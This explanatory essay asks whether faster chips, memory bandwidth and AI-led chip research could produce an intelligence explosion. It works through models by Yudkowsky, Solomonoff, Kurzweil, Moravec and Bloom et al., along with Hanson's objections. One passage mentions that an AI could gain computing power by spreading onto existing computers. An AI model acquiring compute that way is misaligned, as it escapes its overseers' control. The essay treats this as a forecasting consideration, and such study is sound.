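# Does Moore's law drive an AI takeoff? Computing speed, bandwidth and the forecasting of AI progress

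## What do Moore's law, bandwidth and takeoff mean?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a modern chip does arithmetic by switching billions of them on and off. In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), people usually use the phrase more broadly, to mean that computers get exponentially faster and that AI, which runs on them, will therefore keep improving at a similar pace. Some writers also expect AI systems to help design the chips they run on, which would speed up progress further. Others reply that a chip's usefulness is limited by how fast data reaches it, and that this speed has grown more slowly than the speed of arithmetic.

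### Transistors and clock speed

Moore's law goes back to a magazine article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), by Gordon Moore, who then directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. Moore was mainly interested in cost. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the price of the silicon and its package, so each component gets cheaper. Past a certain size, though, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. At any given date, therefore, there is a size with the lowest cost per component. Moore put it at 50 components in 1965, noted that it had been doubling roughly every year, and projected 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*, his trend line ran through just five data points.

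Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth into its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). The annual doubling implied a 65,000-fold rise in complexity since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, a combined factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less space between components. Little waste was left to remove, and Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling to slow to once every two years by the end of the 1970s, which is the rate people now quote.

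Both papers are about how many components fit on a chip. Speed comes up only in the 1965 paper, in a side remark that smaller circuits can run faster for the same power per unit of area. That remark mattered a great deal over the next few decades, which is how Moore's law came to sound like a prediction about speed.

The reason is a scaling rule that the engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues set out in 1974. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, goes through the arithmetic in *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4 and lower its voltage by the same factor, each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Each one also switches 1.4 times as fast. The energy of a single switch is proportional to the electrical capacity of the wiring times the voltage squared. Both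 the capacity and the voltage have fallen by a factor of 1.4, so the energy falls by a factor of 1.4 cubed, or about 2.7. The chip's heat output therefore changes by a factor of 2 × 1.4 ÷ 2.7, or about 1, so the new chip has twice the transistors and runs 40% faster without giving off more heat.

Gains in clock speed depended on falling voltage, and by about 2004 engineers could not lower the voltage much further, partly because very small transistors leak current even when they are off. A chip's power use rises with its clock speed (the number of times per second that its circuits step forward) multiplied by the voltage squared. With the voltage stuck, a faster clock meant a hotter chip, and air cooling can carry away only about 130 watts. The programmer Herb Sutter described the slowdown in *The Free Lunch Is Over* (2004). Intel had passed 2 gigahertz, or two billion steps per second, in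 August 2001, and on the earlier trend should have reached 10 gigahertz by early 2005. Instead, it was selling chips at 3.4 gigahertz and had just cancelled one at 4. The National Research Council estimated that the performance of a single processor grew about a hundredfold per decade before 2004, and only about twofold afterwards.

Rupp, in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, found that transistor counts were still growing exponentially, with a processor from the chipmaker AMD reaching 19 billion. Manufacturers now used the additional transistors for more cores, which are complete processors side by side on one chip. Most software gained less from extra cores than from higher clock speeds. As Sutter pointed out, two cores at 3 gigahertz do not match one at 6, because the cores must coordinate and because many programs run as a chain of steps, each of which needs the previous result.

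The change hurt AI much less. Running or training a modern AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and a chip can do thousands of those multiplications at once. AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, therefore have huge numbers of simple arithmetic units. They have kept getting faster by doing more at the same time, although a task whose steps must be done one after another still gains little.

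### Computing speed, bandwidth and latency

Engineers rate these chips in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions or multiplications of decimal numbers a chip can do each second. Data sheets normally give the maker's stated maximum, called the peak, and real programs run slower than that.

A FLOP/s figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number format used. Computers store numbers in bits, and more bits give finer precision. The traditional format has 32 bits, enough for about seven decimal digits. An 8-bit format can distinguish only 256 values, and a 4-bit format only 16. Developers have found that AI models tolerate this lower precision surprisingly well, and chips now support the smaller formats. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's throughput, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research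 group that tracks trends in AI. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, so by that rule it multiplies the rated speed by eight. Some of the growth in headline speeds therefore reflects lower precision rather than better hardware. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below the 8-bit and 4-bit formats now in common use, so this source of growth is running out.

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes (groups of eight bits) that the chip can move to and from its main memory each second. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which consists of memory chips stacked in layers beside the processor and joined to it by a very wide connection. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists a bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second for Nvidia's H100 of 2022 and 8 trillion for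 its successor, the B200. The B200 can also do up to 9,000 trillion operations per second in a 4-bit format. That is more than 1,100 operations in the time a single byte takes to arrive, so the chip stays busy only if it uses each byte many times. Otherwise, its arithmetic units sit idle and it falls well short of its peak speed.

Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between chips over links such as Nvidia's NVLink. It matters because large AI models are too big for one chip, and the chips that share a model have to exchange results constantly.

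Latency, unlike bandwidth, is the delay before the first byte arrives. A lorry full of hard drives, sent from London to Edinburgh, moves far more data per hour than most internet connections, but the recipient has to wait all day for the first file. Sending ten lorries multiplies the bandwidth by ten but doesn't shorten the wait. In chips, too, latency is often harder to improve than bandwidth. When Sutter was writing, fetching data from main memory often took 10 to 50 times as long as fetching it from the cache, a small store on the processor itself.

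### Takeoff, and three claims about chips

Takeoff is the transition from AI at roughly human level to AI far beyond it, and people dispute how fast it would be. One way it could be fast is through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, the improved systems do that research better, and progress accelerates. The idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965, the year of Moore's article, that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow (quoted in a 2018 blog post by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy). Faster chips are only one of several routes to such an explosion, since an AI system could improve its successors through better software alone.

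The argument involves three separate claims about Moore's law, which are easy to confuse. The first is that faster chips have driven AI progress so far. The second is a forecast that faster chips will help produce even faster ones once AI systems do the research. The third is that computing speed is a good measure of how far AI has come.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Faster chips might have driven AI progress for a decade without ever setting off a loop, for instance if each generation of chips takes so much more research than the last that even tireless AI engineers fall behind. Or past progress might have owed more to bigger budgets and better algorithms than to better chips, and AI engineers might still transform chip design when they arrive. Computing speed can also be a good gauge of AI ability without causing it. If the same investors pay for both chips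 and researchers, computing speed and AI ability will rise together even if the researchers are responsible for all the progress in AI.

Computing speed can help to cause progress and still be an awkward measure of it, as chess shows. Princeton CITP's post plots the strength of chess programs from the 1980s on. Computing capacity and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially, yet the programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line. A forecaster who expected ratings to rise in proportion to computing speed would have been badly wrong. But the rating scale is logarithmic, so the chart is weaker evidence of slow progress than it looks. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so the same straight line is exponential when measured in odds. Whether computing speed is a good gauge of progress depends partly on the units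 used to measure ability, and nobody has agreed on units for AI in general.

The objection about bandwidth most directly concerns measurement. If chips spend much of their time waiting for data, peak FLOP/s overstates what they can do, though the chips may still be improving quickly. The objection counts against the forecast of a feedback loop only if AI engineers would find bandwidth harder to improve than arithmetic speed.

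### One chip, one dollar, all the chips

"Computing speed" is also ambiguous. It can mean the speed of one chip, the speed a dollar buys, or the total capacity of all installed chips, and these have grown at very different rates. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates with Moore's 1975 rate.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, at Moore's 1975 rate | 1.4× | 2 years |
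| Speed of one AI chip, since 2015 | 1.6× | about 18 months |
| Speed per dollar, since the early 2010s | 1.3× | 2.5 years |
| Capacity added each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |

AI chips have sped up faster than Moore's rate for transistors alone would suggest, because better designs and smaller number formats have added to the gain. Speed per dollar has grown more slowly than speed per chip because the chips have also become more expensive. Nvidia's flagship cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but Epoch AI calculates that the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. That is a doubling about every year and a half, faster than the overall trend of a doubling every two and a half years. Number formats probably explain much of the difference, because the H100 has circuits for 8-bit arithmetic, which the P100 lacked.

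The last row of the table gives the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which accumulates into the installed total. If the capacity sold keeps growing at a steady rate, the installed total ends up growing at that rate too. Most of the growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the capacity sold grows about 2.5 times a year. If a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, spending must be nearly doubling annually. Spending can stop growing for reasons unrelated to transistors.

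Counting the total also requires a common unit. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) converts every maker's shipments into "H100-equivalents" by comparing peak speeds in formats of 8 bits or more, so Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100. The conversion leaves out memory and interconnect bandwidth, and any flaw in peak speed as a measure also affects the estimate of the world's capacity.

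Which of these quantities matters depends on the question. A company that wants to train a larger model cares about total capacity and what it costs. A forecaster who imagines AI systems doing research has to distinguish between more systems and faster ones. More chips let more copies work in parallel, but they do not by themselves make any one copy think much faster. The oldest version of the feedback argument is about thinking faster.

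## How could faster chips set off an intelligence explosion?

Suppose AI systems could do the work of chip engineers. When they design a faster chip and move onto it, they think faster and finish the next design in less calendar time. Each doubling of speed then takes less time than the one before. If nothing interrupts the process, infinitely many doublings fit into a few years.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument well known. In *Sites* (1996), an online message he wrote at seventeen, he announced an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. The singularity is a common name for the point at which progress becomes too fast to follow. The essay was mainly meant to convey how incomprehensible minds smarter than ours would be, but it became known for the lines about chips that open later versions, such as *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001).

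*Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, a blog post (Papworth, 2005), quotes an argument that starts from the usual rule that computing speed doubles every two years. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so the rule becomes a doubling every two years of work. A mind on a faster chip gets more work done in a calendar year, so the rule becomes a doubling every two years of subjective time, which is time measured by the thinking a mind gets done. On this argument, the speed of AI systems doubles two years after they match human researchers. The next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... adds up to four years.

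The essay also gave a date, 2021, by calculating when chips would match an estimate of the brain's raw processing power. The feedback argument does not depend on that estimate, because it concerns what happens once AIs can do research, whenever that happens.

### Replacing calendar time with thinking time

Yudkowsky (2008) turned the argument into an equation in a blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He imagined an economy of uploads (human minds running as software) whose factories make the chips they run on. The uploads are no smarter than the people they replace. Their robots get faster at the same rate as their chips, the chips have not yet hit physical limits, and an upload thinks twice as fast whenever computing speed doubles. Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" but used it to isolate the effect of speed. He used "Moore's law" loosely, to mean any exponential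 growth in computing.

Let *s* be computing speed, with the starting speed as 1, and let *t* be calendar time. With human engineers, speed grows exponentially:

s = e^t

Here e is about 2.718, and one unit of time is the time speed takes to grow by that factor. If speed doubles every 18 months, the unit is 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26 months.

Human brains run at a constant speed, so for human engineers a calendar year is also a year of thinking. The historical record therefore fits two hypotheses equally well. Chip speed might grow exponentially with calendar time, or with the time engineers spend thinking and experimenting. Yudkowsky preferred the second because engineers' work is what causes chips to improve.

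Now let *y* be the subjective time that the researchers have lived through. On the second hypothesis, computing speed depends on *y* in the way it used to depend on *t*, so s = e^y. Researchers on chips that run *s* times as fast also get through *s* years of thinking in each calendar year, so dy/dt = s. Putting the two together gives:

dy/dt = e^y

To solve this, rewrite it as e^(−y) dy = dt and integrate both sides. The result is e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant, and therefore:

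y = −ln(C − t)

If the researchers start at y = 0 when t = 0, then C is 1 and computing speed is s = 1/(1 − t). As t approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and speed grows without limit. This is hyperbolic growth. Unlike exponential growth, which is finite at every date, it reaches infinity on a particular date.

That day comes after one unit of time, or about 26 months. The technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives 36 months for the same 18-month doubling time, by adding 18 + 9 + 4.5 + .... The sum is larger because it assumes the researchers keep their old chips until the new ones are twice as fast, while the equation assumes they move onto every small improvement immediately.

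| Speed, relative to the start | Months, improving in steps | Months, improving continuously | Years of thinking done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 18 | 13 | 1.5 |
| 4× | 27 | 19.5 | 3 |
| 8× | 31.5 | 22.7 | 4.5 |
| 64× | 35.4 | 25.6 | 9 |
| 1,024× | just under 36 | just under 26 | 15 |

The last column is the same as it would be for human engineers, who would also need 15 years for ten doublings. The model only fits the same 15 years of work into two or three calendar years, without making chip design easier or the designers better. The first few doublings take most of that time because the researchers are still close to human speed, so a forecast depends heavily on how quickly those doublings arrive.

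The starting speed matters just as much. If the AI researchers begin at a tenth of human speed, and nobody else is doing the research, every figure in the two middle columns becomes ten times as large. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that the first capable AI might think slowly even while using a large share of the world's computers.

Nobody, including Yudkowsky, expects infinite speed, so the practical question is whether growth would follow the hyperbola far enough to matter. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he argues that a claim of such extreme growth needs correspondingly strong evidence. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model in which the human population,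 growing hyperbolically, reached infinity by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at about 11 billion.

The comparison is a fair warning about extending curves, but the two cases differ. The population model fitted a hyperbola to past data, while Yudkowsky's data are only exponential. His hyperbola follows from his causal claim that the same amount of thinking always produces another doubling. Critics therefore have to challenge that claim, for example by arguing that later doublings need more thinking than earlier ones, or that chip research needs more than thinking.

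### Engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them

*Sustained Strong Recursion* uses compound interest to distinguish a one-time gain from one that is continually reinvested. It responds to a commenter on Yudkowsky's blog who had repeatedly said that the loop has been running for decades, because chip designers already use computers to design chips. In the example, a man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays him $500 a year, and spends the $500. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but only once, so his cumulative earnings still grow linearly, by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000. If he keeps reinvesting most of the interest, his wealth grows exponentially.

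The story suggests a test of whether a feedback loop is strong: give the man $10,000 and see whether his rate of earning rises much in the long run. In 2008, Yudkowsky applied this test to Intel by imagining its engineers working with computers from 1998, or with sealed computers from 2018 that they could use but learn nothing from about building such machines. He guessed that "not all that much happens" in either case, and that the next doubling might take 19 months with the old computers or 17 with the new ones, instead of 18. He admitted that he had never worked at Intel. A commenter who had worked there replied that chip design speeds up nearly in proportion to the available computing power.

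He then imagined giving the uploads chips from six doublings in the future, without the knowledge needed to make them. Six doublings multiply speed by 64, so the uploads and everyone else in their economy would think 64 times as fast. They would notice little except that the planets seemed to move more slowly. Seen from outside, research would speed up 64-fold, and the 18 months of work behind the next doubling would take less than nine days. Faster computers speed up only some parts of a human engineer's job, but they would speed up an uploaded engineer's whole job, provided the robots and laboratories kept up.

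### Getting more researchers instead of faster ones

An older calculation produces the same kind of curve without anyone thinking faster. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that falling prices would let people buy more and more artificial computer scientists. Ray Solomonoff worked on how machines can learn general rules from examples. His model has two equations:

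dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, both human and artificial, with its starting size set to 1. *R* is the rate of spending on AI researchers, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. In the first equation, the community grows faster when people spend more or when computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff believed that the cost of computing was halving every four years, which sets *A* at ln 2 ÷ 4, or about 0.173. A community twice as large would halve the cost every two years.

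Solomonoff combined the two equations, with *c* and *x* both equal to 1 at the start, into a single equation for *c*:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term makes the growth hyperbolic, so *c* reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive rate of spending. Solomonoff found that this takes about four and a half years if R is 1, which means spending enough in the first year to buy a second community's worth of researchers at starting prices. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling computing prices make up for much of the difference.

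Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion. Forty years of halving would bring that down to 100 million. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on gives R = 0.1, which puts what he called the "infinity point" about 11 years later. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, since they assume that new technologies will keep making computing cheaper. But he thought the community could still grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

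Solomonoff's model relies on speed per dollar and the total capacity that people buy, whereas Yudkowsky's relies on how fast a single mind runs. A chip that does more arithmetic in parallel, without finishing any one chain of steps sooner, can still run more copies of a researcher, which is enough for Solomonoff's model but not for Yudkowsky's. The weak point of Solomonoff's model is its assumption that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Yudkowsky argues in his post that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years, because many discoveries have to wait for earlier ones.

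In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff suggested instead that a machine with *n* times the capacity would be far more than *n* times as productive, because its parts could share ideas directly and in full detail, while human scientists have to compress theirs into words. That advantage depends on moving data quickly between the parts of a large machine, which would otherwise work more like a group of separate researchers.

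### How much does each idea improve the chips?

Solomonoff and Yudkowsky both arrive at infinity, but a model with a feedback loop need not do so. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, shows this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). He writes V for computing power per unit of cost and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Each depends on the other:

V = c₁·W

dW/dt = c₂·V

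Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂·W, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current amount. The solution is W = W₀·e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the starting amount. Although knowledge improves computers and better computers produce more knowledge, this feedback loop gives only exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.

To get faster growth, Kurzweil adds money. He lets the resources that society spends on computing, N, grow exponentially, as N = c₃·e^(c₄t), and makes knowledge grow in proportion to N times V. The result is double-exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially:

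W = W₀·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t)]

Doublings now get closer together, which Kurzweil thought matched the historical record. He estimated that computing power per unit of cost doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2005. But the acceleration comes from growth in spending, N, which the model takes as given. If N stopped growing, the model would return to ordinary exponential growth. Even with growing spending, W is finite at every date.

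Kurzweil and Yudkowsky differ mainly about how much each new idea increases computing power. In Kurzweil's first equation, V = c₁·W, each new piece of knowledge (W) adds a fixed amount to computing power (V). Kurzweil called this conservative, because innovations usually multiply one another. A better circuit and a better chip layout each speed up a computer by some percentage, whatever its current speed. If every idea multiplies speed by the same factor, computing power grows exponentially with knowledge, and the equation becomes V = e^W.

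The roboticist Hans Moravec made the same assumption nine years before Yudkowsky's post. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started from V = e^W, where V is computing speed and W is knowledge. If human researchers add knowledge at a steady pace, computing speed grows exponentially. If computers do all the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, which gives Yudkowsky's equation, dW/dt = e^W. Kurzweil also worked out this case, using dW/dt = C^W, and found that knowledge becomes infinite at t = 1/ln C. He set it aside because infinite knowledge seemed hard to imagine in a universe with finite matter and energy.

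Growth only slightly faster than exponential can reach infinity in a finite time. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) considers a quantity *x* whose growth rate is *x* raised to some power. With a power of exactly 1, the growth is exponential. With a power of 1 + 1/n, *x* becomes infinite at t = n, so a power of 1.1 gives infinity after ten units of time. Moravec was surprised that so small a change to the equation could produce a singularity. This sensitivity also makes the prediction fragile, because we would have to estimate the power very precisely from past data to tell an explosion from steady growth.

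According to his 2013 report, Yudkowsky put a version of his argument to Kurzweil in person in 2001. He asked why Kurzweil's chart continued the same trend past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain, since minds like that should speed up the trend. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence was what would keep the trend going, and seemed to suggest that chip design would get harder at the same rate as the designers got better. Yudkowsky thought such a match would be a strange coincidence. In his example, minds that run a million times as fast as ours get through the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours, so it would be odd if they still needed 18 months to design their next chip.

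The example is persuasive for speed-ups as large as a millionfold, but less so for a tenfold speed-up, which the extra difficulty of the next generation of chips could cancel out.

### If another resource sets the pace

The researchers might be limited less by how quickly they think than by how quickly they can observe the world and act on it with their instruments and robotic hands. *Sustained Strong Recursion* calls this second speed "sensorimotor bandwidth". If that is the limit, Yudkowsky says, the growth curve for sensors and manipulators should replace the curve for computing speed. The equation becomes dy/dt = R_sm(y), where R_sm is the speed of sensors and manipulators after *y* units of research time.

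Yudkowsky returned to the point in 2013, noting that sensors and manipulators had improved more slowly than computers, so fast-thinking researchers might have to wait for slow robots to finish their experiments. Particle physicists already wait years for accelerators to be built, whereas mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking. He replied that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers' time is scarcer than equipment time, and that engineers have had little reason to build much faster robots while slow human brains were directing them. He conceded that better equipment takes longer to build than software takes to rewrite, and so could still hold back a very rapid takeoff.

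Yudkowsky was writing about senses and hands, but the same substitution works for memory. Suppose that AI researchers think only as fast as their chips can fetch data, so that doubling memory bandwidth doubles their thinking speed. The bandwidth curve then replaces the arithmetic curve. If engineers would need 2.3 years at human speed to double bandwidth, thinking speed becomes infinite in this calculation after 2.3 ÷ ln 2, or about 3.3 years. If they would need 4.1 years, a more pessimistic reading of the hardware record, it becomes infinite after about 5.9 years, compared with about 2.2 years for an 18-month doubling.

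On these assumptions, the memory wall delays the explosion by one to four years but does not prevent it. Any steady exponential growth in bandwidth, however slow, would also only delay it, as long as faster thinking speeds up that growth. To argue that bandwidth prevents the explosion, one has to show that it would stop growing, or that AI engineers who think faster would not improve it any faster.

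A general formula shows why. The researchers must get through every stretch of thinking time, and each stretch takes less calendar time the faster they run. The calendar time for all of it is therefore:

T = ∫ dy / R(y)

If R grows exponentially at any rate, the stretches shrink quickly enough for T to be finite. If R stops rising for good because chips have reached a physical limit, every further year of thinking takes the same amount of calendar time, so T is infinite even if the researchers are running very fast.

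A temporary halt in chip progress only delays the explosion. Yudkowsky imagined that chips designed by humans would have stagnated from 2020 to 2030. The uploads need ten subjective years to get through that gap, which is less than two months of real time if they are running at 64 times human speed when it begins, but a full ten years if they are still running at human speed.

Most real research depends on several resources, only some of which speed up. Thorstad gives the example of a computer program in which nine tenths of the steps can run faster and one tenth cannot. The whole program can never run more than ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth still takes its original time. Similarly, if a tenth of the 18 months behind each new generation of chips were a fixed wait, perhaps for factories to process the silicon, no doubling could take less than 1.8 months. In this model, a step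 that never gets faster prevents the explosion even if it is small, while a large step that gets faster slowly does not.

### Faster minds and better minds

Although Yudkowsky's best-known argument was about Moore's law, he called the law a "red herring" in the 2008 post. He did not believe that anyone could use it to forecast when AI would arrive, or that AI depended on its continuing. The upload model did not interest him much, because it makes researchers faster without making them cleverer. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's brain volume, but it cannot do in four years what a person does in one, and it could not learn algebra however much time it had. Improving a mind's design might therefore matter far more than running the same design faster.

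By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to play much of a role in an intelligence explosion. He thought better algorithms would probably bring larger gains than better chips, and that an AI could get more computing power by spreading onto existing computers, which would be much quicker than waiting for a factory to make new ones. He also cited the stall in processor speeds since 2004, which weakens the assumption that a mind thinks faster with every new chip.

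These later views don't contradict the equation, but they make it less useful for forecasting. If better software can set off an explosion, we can't use progress in chips to predict when it will start. Chips would matter most if software improvements ran out early and AI systems needed better hardware to keep improving.

### Hanson's objection

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the 2008 post with the comments that followed. The economist Robin Hanson had been arguing with Yudkowsky for weeks about whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who planned in the 1960s to have a team build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and so on. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of everyone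 else. But the tools did not make the team dramatically more productive, even at improving the tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

When Yudkowsky presented his equation, Hanson replied that "recursive" could mean either growth that accelerates or a loop in which several things help one another grow. Yudkowsky still had to show that faster researchers would produce the first, Hanson argued, and many loops of the second kind never accelerate. Kurzweil's first two equations describe one such loop. Hanson also called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out "the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models". Economists' growth models typically include factors such as investment, equipment and labour, each of which can hold back the others.

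Yudkowsky answered that he meant neither of these. By recursion he meant turning a curve that describes progress over time, y = F(t), into dy/dt = F(y), so that the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. The result depends on F. If F is flat, growth can stall "for a billion years", as when a program optimises itself once and then finds nothing more to improve. On Engelbart, he said that the tools had raised the team's productivity too little to produce the next round of improvements, like a bond with a very low rate of interest.

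This deals with the complaint about definitions but does not supply the missing factors. Hanson asked where the line fell between a "tremendous" effect and a merely "fractional" one, and said he could not see how to extend the idea to more realistic models. Yudkowsky had already agreed that the upload economy was unrealistic and had mentioned some of what it omitted, such as the ability to buy more researchers as computing gets cheaper, but he did not build the fuller model in that exchange.

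Hanson's earlier essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?* gives some reason to think that the omissions matter. It notes that computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, while consumption per person had doubled only about every 35 years. The economy, which depends on much besides computers, did not keep pace with them. But people were still doing most of the thinking throughout that period, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if computers did it.

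Hanson does not think growth would stay slow in that case. In one of his models, as Yudkowsky's 2013 report describes it, businesses turn computers into skilled workers by running uploaded minds, and the economy then doubles in months. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree more about what would limit machine researchers than about whether they would speed up progress. For chips, those limits depend on how much of the design and manufacturing work is thinking, and how much more thinking each new generation needs.

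## Would Moore's law speed up if AI did the research?

Yudkowsky's equation, dy/dt = e^y, assumes that every doubling of chip speed takes the same amount of thinking. In practice, each doubling has taken more research than the last. The loop still accelerates unless this difficulty grows faster than the speed of the researchers, and economists have measured roughly how fast it has grown.

### How much research a doubling takes

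*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares the growth of chip density (the number of transistors on a chip) with the growth of the research behind it. Density doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or about 35% a year with continuous compounding. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, or 6.8% a year, so a unit of effort in 2014 produced only an eighteenth as much percentage growth in density as in 1971. The version published in 2020 also gives the 18-fold figure.

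To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired. Some of the money went on machines and materials, so the figure covers more than researchers' work.

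### From research effort to *r*

Whether a feedback loop accelerates depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times a technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort grows about 7% a year, so it doubles about every ten years. Transistor density doubles five times over the same period, so *r* is about 5.

A standard model from growth economics shows why 1 is the threshold. Let *A* be the level of chip technology and *S* the research effort:

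dA/dt = A^φ · S^λ

The exponent λ describes what happens when more people work at once. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of the technology:

growth rate of A = A^(φ−1) · S^λ

If φ is below 1, the first factor shrinks as the technology improves, so effort must keep rising to hold growth steady. For the two factors to cancel exactly, (1 − φ) times the growth rate of *A* must equal λ times the growth rate of *S*. Rearranging gives:

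r = (growth rate of A) ÷ (growth rate of S) = λ/(1 − φ)

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and found that 1 − φ is 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2, so φ is 0.8 and *r* is again 5. For the American economy as a whole, they put 1 − φ at 3.4, which implies an *r* of only about 0.3. Chip research became only slightly harder with each doubling, but the industry made so much progress that the difficulty rose quickly from year to year.

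Now let AI systems do all the research, so that better chips mean proportionally more research effort. Replacing *S* with a multiple of *A* gives:

dA/dt ∝ A^(φ+λ)

The growth rate is then proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). It rises as chips improve if φ + λ > 1, which is equivalent to *r* > 1. If φ is 0.8 and λ is 1, each doubling of chip technology multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

The table assumes that the AI researchers are initially just able to sustain a two-year doubling, that they move onto better chips immediately, and that λ is 1.

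| Returns to research (*r*) | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Growth becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra difficulty (Yudkowsky) | 1.4 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 2 | 1.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | never |
| 0.5 | 2.9 years | 5.8 years | 11.5 years | never |

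In this model, an 18-fold rise in effort is not a serious problem for Yudkowsky's argument, because it postpones the infinity by only about nine months. The loop would still accelerate even with an *r* of 2.

### How solid is the estimate of 5?

Companies do many kinds of research, and only some of it makes chips denser. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with several other measures of research effort. Dividing 35% by each measure's growth rate gives a range for *r*.

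| Research that counts | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18× | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Semiconductor share of each firm's research, judged by patents | 8× | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates | 26× | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347× | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel figure is the least informative. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its growth mostly reflects its rise from almost nothing. *r* is still well above 1 on every count.

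Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on what counts as an idea. If each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, researchers became 18 times less productive. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, they became about 64,000 times more productive. This is a fair criticism of Bloom et al.'s title, but it doesn't affect *r*, which compares two growth rates and doesn't depend on how an idea is defined. With φ at 0.8, a given amount of research adds more transistors each year but raises the total by a smaller percentage, so both descriptions fit the same curve.

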